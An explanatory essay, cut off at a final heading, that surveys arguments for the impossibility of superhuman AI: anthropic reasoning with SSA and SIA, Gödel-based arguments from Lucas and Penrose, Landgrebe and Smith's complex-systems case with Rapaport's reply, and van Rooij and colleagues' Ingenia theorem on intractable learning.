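# Is superhuman artificial intelligence impossible? The anthropic and observational arguments

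## What "impossible" can mean, and how one reasons from one's own existence

Superhuman artificial intelligence is a machine that exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described something similar, which he called an ultraintelligent machine. He pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the first such machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Many writers have since asked how soon such a machine will be built. Others doubt that it can be built, or think that it very probably won't be. Some doubters offer proofs that a machine cannot match a human mind. Others start from the odder evidence that we find ourselves to be humans and not vast artificial minds, or that astronomers see no trace of such minds in the sky.

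This dispute is hard to follow because people use "impossible" for claims of very different strength, and because the arguments from our own existence depend on rules of probability that philosophers disagree about.

### Human-level, superhuman and AI++

A human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses nearly this definition but also counts machines that do better than humans. Shulman and Bostrom think a machine at exactly human level in every field is unlikely, because software already beats people in many of them. The first machine to reach human level in its weakest field would probably be well past it in others.

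In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI+" for any machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which is close to what "superhuman AI" means here. He uses "AI++" for a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

These are very far apart. A machine that proves theorems slightly better than the best mathematician, argues cases slightly better than the best lawyer, and so on through the list, is superhuman, but the mathematician could still read its proofs and the lawyer could follow its briefs. AI++ would be as far beyond the mathematician as the mathematician is beyond a mouse, which can't follow a proof or even find out that proofs exist.

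To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers needs the separate premise that machines slightly better than us will go on to build much better ones, as Good supposed. Someone can accept superhuman AI and reject that premise without contradiction. This matters because the best-developed anthropic argument, in Pereira's *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is primarily about AI++. Both definitions assume that one scale of intelligence fits mice, people and machines. Chalmers adopts this as a simplification, while Pereira thinks a rigorous scale is achievable but doesn't supply one. The comparison with mice is best taken as a rough picture of the gap.

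### Five claims that go by one name

The strongest sceptical claim is that superhuman AI is logically impossible, meaning that the idea contradicts itself, as a largest whole number does. Only a proof from definitions could support this claim, and such a proof looks unlikely because "superhuman" just means better than humans. For the claim to be true, human minds would have to be the best minds that could exist under any laws of nature. Some machines are logically impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But nobody has shown that humans can do this either, so an AI might not need this ability to be superhuman.

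Physical impossibility is the weaker claim that the laws of our universe rule out such a machine, as they rule out a ship that travels faster than light. A sceptic could try to show that physics limits information processing to the level of the human brain or just above it. Chalmers grants that physics limits both speed and intelligence, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be near the limit. The sceptic could also deny that the brain is a mechanical system. If thinking depends on something that no arrangement of physical parts can supply, then no machine will think as well as we do. Chalmers regards this as perhaps the most important objection left after he has set the others aside.

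Another claim is that computers in particular cannot achieve superhuman intelligence. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose later argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, and adds that even if they succeed, an AI need not be a computer. Penrose, for instance, allows that the brain is a mechanical system that exploits certain quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers could in principle build a device that exploits them too. A sound proof about computation would rule out every AI that runs on ordinary computers, but it would not prove that AI is physically impossible.

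John Searle argued that a program could behave exactly as a person does and still understand nothing. This is compatible with superhuman AI as defined above, since the definition concerns how well a machine performs tasks. His argument does matter to whether such a machine would have a mind, and therefore to whether anyone could have found themselves *being* one.

A fourth sceptic concedes that the machine could exist but says that finding or running it would take more resources than anyone will ever have. Suppose a design has 300 yes-or-no settings and only one combination works. There are about 10^90 combinations, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will find the right one by trying them in turn. This type of claim can be supported by the mathematics of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, or by evidence about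 how lucky evolution had to be. Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme case, which they call Hard Intelligence, where workable designs are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. The assumption about method is usually the weakest part of the argument, because a designer who has some idea which settings matter does not need to try every combination.

Finally, superhuman AI might be possible, even affordable, and still never be built. Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for things that could stop people from using a capacity they have. He lists disasters (such as a nuclear war), disinclination, and active prevention (such as an effective ban). Almost any evidence about the future, including anthropic evidence, can support a claim of this type. Pereira says he has not shown that we will categorically not build AI++. He thinks there is probably some obstacle,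 whether self-destruction, sheer difficulty or something nobody has thought of, but he does not identify which.

An even weaker claim, easy to confuse with this one, is that artificial minds will not make up most of the minds that ever exist. This would be true in a world with a handful of AI++s and a great many people. Pereira's reasoning leads to this claim first and needs further premises to reach "we will probably not create AI++".

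### Updating by odds

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists as the observer one is. All of it runs on a single piece of arithmetic, Bayes's rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 on a hypothesis mean a probability of three quarters. When evidence comes in, multiply:

new odds on A against B = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

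The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gives a standard example in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. Two urns look alike, but one holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You toss a coin to choose an urn, then draw a ball at random and get number 7. Before the draw, the odds that you had the ten-ball urn were 1 to 1. The chance of drawing number 7 is one in ten from that urn and one in a million from the other, so the draw multiplies the odds by 100,000. They are now 100,000 to 1 that you have the ten-ball urn, a probability of 99.999%.

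The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If you had begun with good reason to think the large urn a million times likelier, you would still favour it by 10 to 1 after seeing the same ball. Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses leaves the odds unchanged.

Observation selection effects mislead us in that last way. They are biases that arise because only some states of affairs contain anyone to observe them. Bostrom introduces the idea in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, another chapter of the book, with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Suppose you catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, with a net that cannot hold shorter ones. The catch is not evidence that the pond has no small fish, because you would have caught only longer fish whether or not it had small ones.

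Our existence limits what we can observe. However few planets produce intelligent life, everyone who wonders how easily it evolves comes from a planet where it did. Bostrom argues that the mere fact that intelligence evolved on Earth therefore does not favour the hypothesis that it evolves easily over the hypothesis that it rarely evolves, so long as both imply that it arises somewhere.

### God's Coin Toss

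To apply Bayes's rule to your own existence, you need the probability that you would observe what you do. Philosophers have two main ways of assigning it. The first is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were chosen at random from a set of observers called your reference class.

Hardly anybody objects to this kind of reasoning in easy cases. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagines a world that consists of a hundred cells with a prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are in one of them and can't see which colour it is. Most people say the probability that it is blue is 90%. That probability reflects what you don't know, so the prisoners needn't have been assigned to cells at random. They may have sat in the same cells since the beginning of the universe, as long as they know nothing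 that hints at the colour.

The number of prisoners is fixed there. Trouble starts when the number of observers is the very thing in question. Shulman and Bostrom use this case:

God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. He has told everyone the rules. You see that the number on your door is 10 or lower. Which way did the coin probably land?

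If you follow SSA, you reason in two steps. Before you see your room number, the odds of heads to tails are 1 to 1, because the coin is fair and everyone created, on either outcome, is in your position. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If the coin landed heads, all ten people are in those rooms, so the chance of this finding was 1. If it landed tails, ten of the thousand people are in those rooms, so the chance was 1 in 100. The finding is 100 times as likely if the coin landed heads, so the odds become 100 to 1, and the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%.

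The other approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which says that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. (Writers usually use "SIA" for the two assumptions together.) Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so the odds on heads are 1 to 100 before you see the room number. Seeing it multiplies those odds by 100, as before, which brings them to 1 to 1, so the probability of heads is one half.

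| | Probability of heads before seeing the room number | After learning it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

You can check the SIA answer by counting the people who have exactly your evidence. There are ten if the coin landed heads and ten if it landed tails, so the evidence favors neither, and the probability of heads stays at one half. SSA differs only in using the *fraction* of the reference class that has your evidence, rather than the number of people. Supporters of each method can point to cases where the other leads to very strange conclusions.

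### Who is in the reference class, and for how long

SSA's answer depends on whom you include in the reference class. If it includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, then all of its members share your finding under either outcome, and, as Shulman and Bostrom note, the probability falls from 100/101 back to one half.

In a neater example from Bostrom, a machine puts a man in Room 1 whichever way a fair coin falls, and if it falls heads, the machine also puts a second man or a rock in Room 2. You learn that you are the man in Room 1. If heads would have added a second man, SSA gives heads a probability of one third, because on heads you might have been him. If heads would have added a rock, the probability is one half, because you could not have been a rock. So the probability you should give heads depends on whether the thing in Room 2 would be in your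 reference class, even though you know that you are not it.

If Room 2 contains a superintelligent computer, it is no longer obvious whether the occupant belongs in your reference class. Bostrom lists such computers as borderline cases, along with angels, posthumans, chimpanzees and Neanderthals, and says only that an intellect perhaps cannot be disqualified for being too smart. Anyone making an SSA argument about future machines has to decide whether to include them. Under SIA, the choice mostly stops mattering. Adding beings to the reference class makes your own situation a smaller fraction of it, which counts against a hypothesis that contains many of them, but SIA favors that hypothesis by the same factor because it contains those extra beings.

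SSA gives equal weight to a mind that lasts a fraction of a second and one that lasts eighty years, even though the first has far less experience. Bostrom therefore proposed a version of SSA that counts observer-moments, short stretches of one observer's experience, instead of whole lives. In this version, you reason as if your present moment were a random draw from all the moments in the reference class. Pereira also gives larger minds proportionally more weight in the draw.

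### Emeralds and doomsday

Many people object to this reasoning when it is applied to future AIs, though it may seem harmless when God fills all his rooms at the same time. An argument about future AIs treats you as a sample from a class whose other members mostly don't exist yet, and the objectors don't see how they could have been one of those members.

The philosopher John Leslie answered with a story about emeralds. Three people each receive an emerald in one century. Several centuries later, after they have died, five thousand others each receive one. You have an emerald and know the plan, but you don't know which century you live in. Leslie argued that you should bet on the later century, because if everyone with an emerald bet on the earlier one, three would win and five thousand would lose. Those numbers stay the same even if you reason that, in the earlier century, the five thousand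 wouldn't be alive yet and you would have had no chance of being among them. SSA puts the probability that you live in the later century at 5000/5003, or 99.94%.

Bostrom admits that counting winners does not quite settle the matter. A rule that assigned each person, by name, the correct bet would produce only winners, but it would be useless to people who couldn't identify the right rule. His better argument is that if everyone in the experiment assigns the same probability, the SSA figure is the only one at which an outsider can't arrange bets that guarantee the group a loss. That seems a good reason to accept sampling across time, at least where both groups are certain to exist. In Leslie's story the five thousand are part of a settled plan, so it doesn't address whether one may sample in the same way when the later people might never exist. God's Coin Toss raises that question, and the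 two rules give different answers.

The doomsday argument applies that further step to the whole human race. The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of it first, and Leslie published it in 1989. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and on ordinary evidence you give the smaller total a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. You are roughly the 60 billionth human to be born, and this birth rank corresponds to ball number 7. If you are a random sample from all humans, the chance of having that exact rank is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the larger, so your rank is 1,000 times as likely on the smaller total. The odds become 1,000 to 19 in favour of the smaller total, and its probability rises from 5% to about 98%.

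Leslie stressed that this shift in probability does not prove early extinction, because someone who began with enough confidence in a long future may remain fairly confident afterwards. SIA removes the shift entirely. It first favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000, and taking birth rank into account then returns the odds to 1 to 19. Olum (2002) defends this solution in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, agrees that the cancellation is exact but rejects SIA as ad hoc. Bostrom accepts neither SIA nor the doomsday conclusion.

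One can make the same kind of argument about artificial minds instead of later humans, starting from the observation that we are human rather than the observation that we are early.

In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom assumes that a computer simulation of a brain could be conscious. If advanced civilisations run very many simulations of people like us, most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we are probably among them.

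### Where the parties stand

Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus hold, for different reasons, that no ordinary computation can do what a human mind does. A more recent argument grants that a computer could do it in principle, but claims that getting one to learn human-level intelligence from data would take more resources than anyone could obtain. Pereira argues, without making any claim about computation, that if AI++s were going to account for most of the experience there ever is, we should expect to be AI++s. Others argue that spreading machine civilisations should have left marks visible to astronomers, who have found none.

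On the other side, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will in time be able to emulate it. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Others reject the method itself. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, replaces Leslie's emerald-holders with green balls from a group of three and a group of five thousand, gets the same 5000/5003, and concludes that it makes no difference to the reasoning whether the things counted are observers. He thinks the difficulty is an old one in statistics, namely that nobody has said how the selection took place.

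One recurring disagreement is whether our own evolution shows that intelligence is findable, or whether the selection effect cancels that evidence. Shulman and Bostrom show that the answer depends partly on the choice between SSA and SIA, since someone who accepts SIA will give Hard Intelligence almost no credence, whatever the fossils look like. That choice is also disputed, as is whether artificial minds count as observers, which Pereira's argument requires.

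Evidence about what machines can do could count more against some of these positions than others. A computer that did something ruled out by one of the proofs would refute that proof. It would be much weaker evidence against Pereira's conclusion, which is about AI++ and is qualified with "probably".

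## The view that the human mind cannot be computed or modelled

The oldest of the proofs rests on the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of starting formulas, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further formulas from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers cannot prove some true formulas of arithmetic.

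Gödel showed how to construct a true formula that a consistent formal system of arithmetic cannot prove. By coding formulas and proofs as numbers, he wrote an arithmetical formula that amounts to "this formula has no proof in this system". If the system proved this formula, it could also check that proof by arithmetic and so prove that the formula does have a proof, which would be a contradiction. So if the system is consistent, the formula has no proof, and since that is what the formula means, it is true. Anyone who has followed this argument has recognised a truth that the system cannot prove.

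### From arithmetic to minds

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument about machines, which runs as follows:

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so its makers have given it a definite number of types of operation and a definite number of initial assumptions.
2. We could write down each operation as a rule and each assumption as an axiom. Whatever arithmetic the machine produces as true is then a theorem of a formal system.
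3. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A human being can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the human can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not a complete model of the human's mind.
6. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Giving the machine its missing sentence as an extra axiom produces a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas argues that programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help, because the endless supply of axioms must come from some finite rule, and the system that includes that rule has a Gödel sentence too. Randomness doesn't help either. A machine that asserts formulas at random is a poor model of a mathematician, and one that chooses at random among valid steps still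 proves only what the system can prove. In a 1990 remark quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas calls his argument a schema for constructing a disproof, in which he finds the Gödel sentence of whatever machine is proposed.

Even if every step is sound, the argument establishes only what Lucas wants to show, that a machine and a mind are not the same. He expects machines to outdo human minds at many things, and he admits that the question they cannot answer may be trivial. A machine that failed only to recognise its own Gödel sentence could still be superhuman, since the definition covers *virtually* all cognitive tasks, not every one.

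### Do we know that we are consistent?

Most critics attack step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove that conditional as well as we can. To conclude that the sentence is true, we also have to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

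A mathematician may feel entirely confident that a small system, such as ordinary arithmetic, never leads to a contradiction. But the argument concerns a machine that supposedly matches everything the mathematician can do, and its rules might fill a library. Nobody could read through them and see that they are consistent. If you are such a machine, you cannot see that your own Gödel sentence is true, so the supposed difference between you and the machine disappears.

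Lucas discusses a bolder version of this objection, suggested to him by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that people are inconsistent machines. He replies that an inconsistent system can prove every formula, whereas people won't assert just anything, and they withdraw one half of a contradiction when they notice it. He compares our inconsistencies to the occasional malfunctions of a machine that basically works. The second theorem forbids only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system, so a mind can still argue informally that it is consistent. Lucas thinks it has to assume this anyway if it is to think at all.

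This makes it reasonable to assume that we are consistent, but the argument works only if we are. An assumption we can't do without may still be false, and Lucas himself recalls that the intuitive theory of sets looked safe until someone found a contradiction in it. An engineer could also build a machine that assumes its own consistency in the same informal way. Lucas would reply that this machine also follows rules and so has another Gödel sentence. That is true, but we would again have to know that the rules are consistent before we could claim to see that the sentence is true.

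### Penrose's second argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the second contains a new version that most readers missed. Penrose (1996) restates this version in reply to his critics. It starts from the assumption that you are F, a system that captures every method of mathematical proof that humans could in principle follow. You trust your methods of proof, so you conclude that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Adding the assumption "I am F" to F gives a new system, F′. If you are F, then F′ is also sound, so its Gödel sentence is true and F′ cannot prove it. But you have just derived that sentence from the assumption that you are F, and F′ was supposed to include derivations of that kind, so you are not F.

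This version doesn't require anyone to inspect the rules of F. Chalmers objects that the contradiction comes from believing oneself to be sound. Any reasoner that fully trusts its own soundness runs into this kind of contradiction, whether or not it is a computer, so the contradiction doesn't reveal anything specific to computers. Penrose answers that a reasoner can safely trust itself on a limited class of statements, those saying that a particular computation never stops. He describes an idealised oracle that always judges such statements correctly and can believe in its own correctness without paradox. But the oracle is sound by definition, whereas the soundness of human mathematicians is in dispute.

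Penrose's first, simpler argument concludes only that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound algorithm to find mathematical truth. Gödel had left open the possibility that we run on a sound algorithm but could never know that it is sound. Penrose grants that this is logically possible but thinks it far-fetched, because natural selection would have had to give our ancestors a procedure that gets advanced mathematics right, even though advanced mathematics did nothing for their survival. He thinks evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity is not computational. It is plausible that evolution favoured a general capacity, but such a capacity might be computational too, so this gives no reason to think it isn't.

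The word "knowably" matters for artificial intelligence. A large neural network is an algorithm, and an engineer can print out every number in it, but nobody can tell from the printout whether it reasons soundly about mathematics. Penrose argues that anyone who knew the process that produced such an algorithm could construct the formal system it corresponds to. But they would still need to see that the system was sound, and knowing the training process doesn't show that.

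Penrose's argument concerns what mathematicians could perceive in principle, once they had corrected all their mistakes. A machine could fall short of that standard and still be superhuman, because it only has to do better than actual mathematicians.

### Complex systems and the missing model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible without using Gödel's work. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argue that AGI would have to reproduce human dialogue, and that no program can do so because no mathematical model of such dialogue is possible. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), now in its second edition, extends the argument to intelligence as a whole. They maintain that AI equal to or beyond human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, and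 they count as AGI any machine that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. The core argument has not changed since the first edition of 2022, but the book now covers large language models and practical know-how, and has a new chapter on the limits of physics.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the newest version of this view. They define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to a new situation without any preparation. They argue that it comes from the whole human organism in its surroundings, which is a complex system in a sense they take from thermodynamics. Several forces act on the system's parts at once, and how the parts affect one another depends on which parts they are. Energy flows through the system, so it never settles into equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on context, and because it evolves,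 even the range of states it could be in (its "phase space") keeps changing. Equations can describe such a system only partially, which *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares to the way a forecast captures some of the weather. Since a computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, they conclude that we can't build a machine that reproduces a system we can't model.

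The formal part of the case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each coin toss multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Across a large group of gamblers, average wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a gambler who plays for a long time gets about as many wins as losses. Each pair of one win and one loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round, so almost every gambler eventually goes broke.

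In machine learning, training a network means adjusting it until its average error on a set of examples is small. This guarantees a small error on later cases only if they come from the same statistical distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so later cases will always come from a different distribution and the guarantee fails.

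Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic modelled it completely, so a process can be non-ergodic and still be modelled mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith recognise this and say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which one cannot treat as regular. But they also grant that language models capture mostly correct syntax, so some human behaviour is regular enough to learn. They then need to show which behaviour isn't, and whether a process is ergodic doesn't settle that. A method may also work without a guarantee that it will.

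They also answer the objection that a computer could simulate the brain, since the brain is a physical system. They are materialists, and they argue that nobody can obtain the equations and the starting state of the brain's roughly 10^26 interacting particles, not that its workings would be uncomputable if we knew them. This is a large concession, because it replaces a claim of mathematical impossibility with one about what people will ever be able to find out, the fourth of the five claims set out earlier. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would give no predictive model of an open environment. But a machine that did whatever one person's brain does would be as intelligent as that person, who has no such model either.

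Landgrebe and Smith argue that language models' impressive test scores partly reflect test questions that leaked into the training data. Their main evidence is an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, and also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions. Landgrebe and Smith rightly acknowledge that a bad test doesn't show the ability is missing. But they predict that machines will fail constantly renewed tests, because machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any paragraph a user types is a sequence that nobody has typed before, and models cope with those. Testing what Landgrebe and Smith probably mean would require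 problems that call for a new method, not only new wording.

### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university in Buffalo, thinks the book's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "cannot". Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, and compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but he says their evidence supports only the first. They examine existing methods and find each one inadequate, and their wording often reflects this limit, as when they write of "any known type" of model.

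A proof of the stronger claim would have to look like Turing's proof about halting, which assumes that the program exists and derives a contradiction. The book has no such derivation, nor is there a counterpart to the laws of physics that forbid perpetual motion. Landgrebe and Smith say that future mathematics would need discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled these out. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined the calculus either.

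Rapaport's other objection is that AGI may not need a perfect model. He distinguishes simulating a mind, which means producing the same outputs by any method, from emulating it, which also means going through the same steps. He thinks most AI researchers want only to simulate a mind, and their systems need only perform somewhere within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, ask that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but people drive without it. We all act on incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport suggests that we have to, because a creature that took account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

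In their published reply, the two authors deny that they ever demanded a perfect model. They say that human mathematics can capture only regularities, and that nobody can model even a parrot solving an unfamiliar foraging problem at any level of exactness. Rapaport had asked what turbulence, one of the book's examples, has to do with thinking. They reply that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence and that electrical activity spreads through the brain in a similar way.

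That deals with the word "perfect" but doesn't answer Rapaport's first objection. Landgrebe and Smith believe that our biology limits our mathematics to regularities, which may be true, but it is a conjecture about all future mathematicians. And turbulence in the blood is a problem for AI only if thinking depends on the fine detail of the flow, and not just on the blood delivering oxygen. Rapaport's case is also incomplete, as he more or less acknowledges. He asks how small the gap between a partial model and the world must be before a machine can manage in the world, and has no answer. He has shown that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved AGI impossible, but not that partial models will be good enough.

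### Does a trained machine need a model of the brain?

One premise of the book's argument, as Rapaport reconstructs it, is that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Language models give a reason to doubt this premise. Engineers choose a flexible formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The engineers don't write equations for a brain, and they don't have to devise in advance any model of human behaviour that the network ends up with.

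One argument that AGI is possible relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as you like. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function, which behaviour in an open world may not be. Their reply defeats this argument but does not show that training must fail. Showing that would require a proof about the resources learning takes, which other authors have tried to supply.

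The book also made a claim about data that now looks doubtful. As Rapaport quotes it, nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation taken as a whole. The first edition appeared in 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November of that year. Rapaport thinks ChatGPT arguably does give such responses, though he denies that it understands them. There are far too many possible conversations to collect, but a network that picks up reusable patterns doesn't need an example of each one. The impossibility of sampling every conversation is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a network can't learn to respond appropriately, although this doesn't prove that training can handle every sort of novelty.

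People also learn from a past that differs from their future. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain is nothing but matter and that it can deal with things it has never encountered. They therefore need to explain what property of that matter no engineered arrangement could share.

### Machines that are not digital computers

Lucas says explicitly that his argument, even if sound, would not rule out machines of some other kind. He considers Turing's suggestion that a machine above some critical level of complexity might begin to have ideas of its own, and he allows that this could happen. He says we should then stop calling it a machine and say that its makers had created a mind. People could then bring minds into the world in two ways, by having children or by building very complicated systems of valves and relays. On this view, engineers are free to build a system that answers the Gödel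 question correctly if they can, but it should not be called a machine.

Penrose's view of the brain allows for a non-computational device, but he applies his newer argument to any system, computational or not, that we could know and write a Gödel sentence for. If that argument is correct, engineers could not build a mind like ours from a complete specification of how it reasons, but they might still build one that they didn't fully understand.

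Landgrebe and Smith's argument has the widest scope, because it concerns designing things from mathematical models and so covers analogue and quantum devices as well as digital ones. It is weaker when applied to living things, because people have produced complex systems without models for thousands of years. Shepherds bred sheepdogs long before anyone knew about genes, by choosing the parents and keeping the puppies that herded well. Someone who tried to breed or grow a better brain in this way would face enormous practical difficulties and serious moral objections, but the lack of a mathematical model would not stop them. The argument also does not rule out the resulting brain being cleverer than ours.

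## The view that learning human-level intelligence is computationally out of reach

A machine that learns from examples doesn't need anybody to write down a model of the mind, but a sceptic can still ask how much time and data the learning would take. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the main attempt to answer with a theorem, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they assume that thinking is a form of computation, so they accept that a program with human-level intelligence could exist. They argue that nobody can find it by machine learning, because any learning method would need an astronomical amount of time and data.

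### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a human-like AI under ideal conditions. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The data are pairs of a situation and a behaviour, such as a question and what somebody said in reply. Both are written as strings of zeros and ones, and n is the number of digits in the description of a situation. The pairs come from a probability distribution, D, which captures what people do in different situations. Ingenia can draw pairs from D but never sees D itself. The finished program can be at most K digits long, because any computer has limited memory.

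Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the behaviours that a human might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

for situations that come from D. The fraction is the share of all behaviours that are human-like in that situation, which is how often blind guessing would succeed. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. The learning method needn't work every time either, as long as it succeeds with some probability δ(n). Both quantities can be tiny, but for large n each must be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d.

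Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like in any given situation. Random guessing then succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time passes. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set the threshold this low. They reason that if no method can meet it, no method can produce a real AGI, which would have to do far better with far messier data.

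### Why a fast learner would be too powerful

Complexity theory counts a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, n. For n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n needs about 10^30. P is the class of problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a fast method can check. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where anyone can check a completed grid quickly but filling one in seems to take a lot of trial and error. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

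Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw as many strings of n digits as you like, each labelled 0 or 1. You know that either some efficient program of length k or less predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. Labels can follow a short rule and still look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the rule, as the output of a good cipher does.

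Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give it the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Test the program it returns on fresh strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

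The learner will sooner or later return a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, but it can't if no short program beats the coin. So a fast learner would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, and therefore to every problem in NP. Computer scientists widely believe that no such solution exists, even one that uses random choices and occasionally errs, though nobody has proved it. If they're right, Ingenia's fast learner doesn't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

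### What they conclude from it

They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual use but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because engineers who could quickly learn the pieces and put them together would have solved an intractable problem. In the press release reproduced in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, van Rooij calls AGI "impossible", and Guest says we would run out of natural resources long before we got close.

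Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's standard of doing slightly better than blind guessing. That standard is so low that the claim is hard to defend. Chatbots routinely give sensible replies to questions, and a random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the likeness to humans disappears under rigorous testing. Such tests can reveal mistakes no person would make, but a system can make them and still perform far above chance. No set of observations can refute a theorem about what happens as n grows without limit. Still, if the theorem applied to ordinary conversation, it would be very surprising that trained systems beat chance there so easily.

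The theorem also concerns learning to behave like people, whereas superhuman AI only has to outperform them. A machine that solves problems by methods no human would use could do badly at Ingenia's task and still be superhuman.

### Guerzhoy's reply

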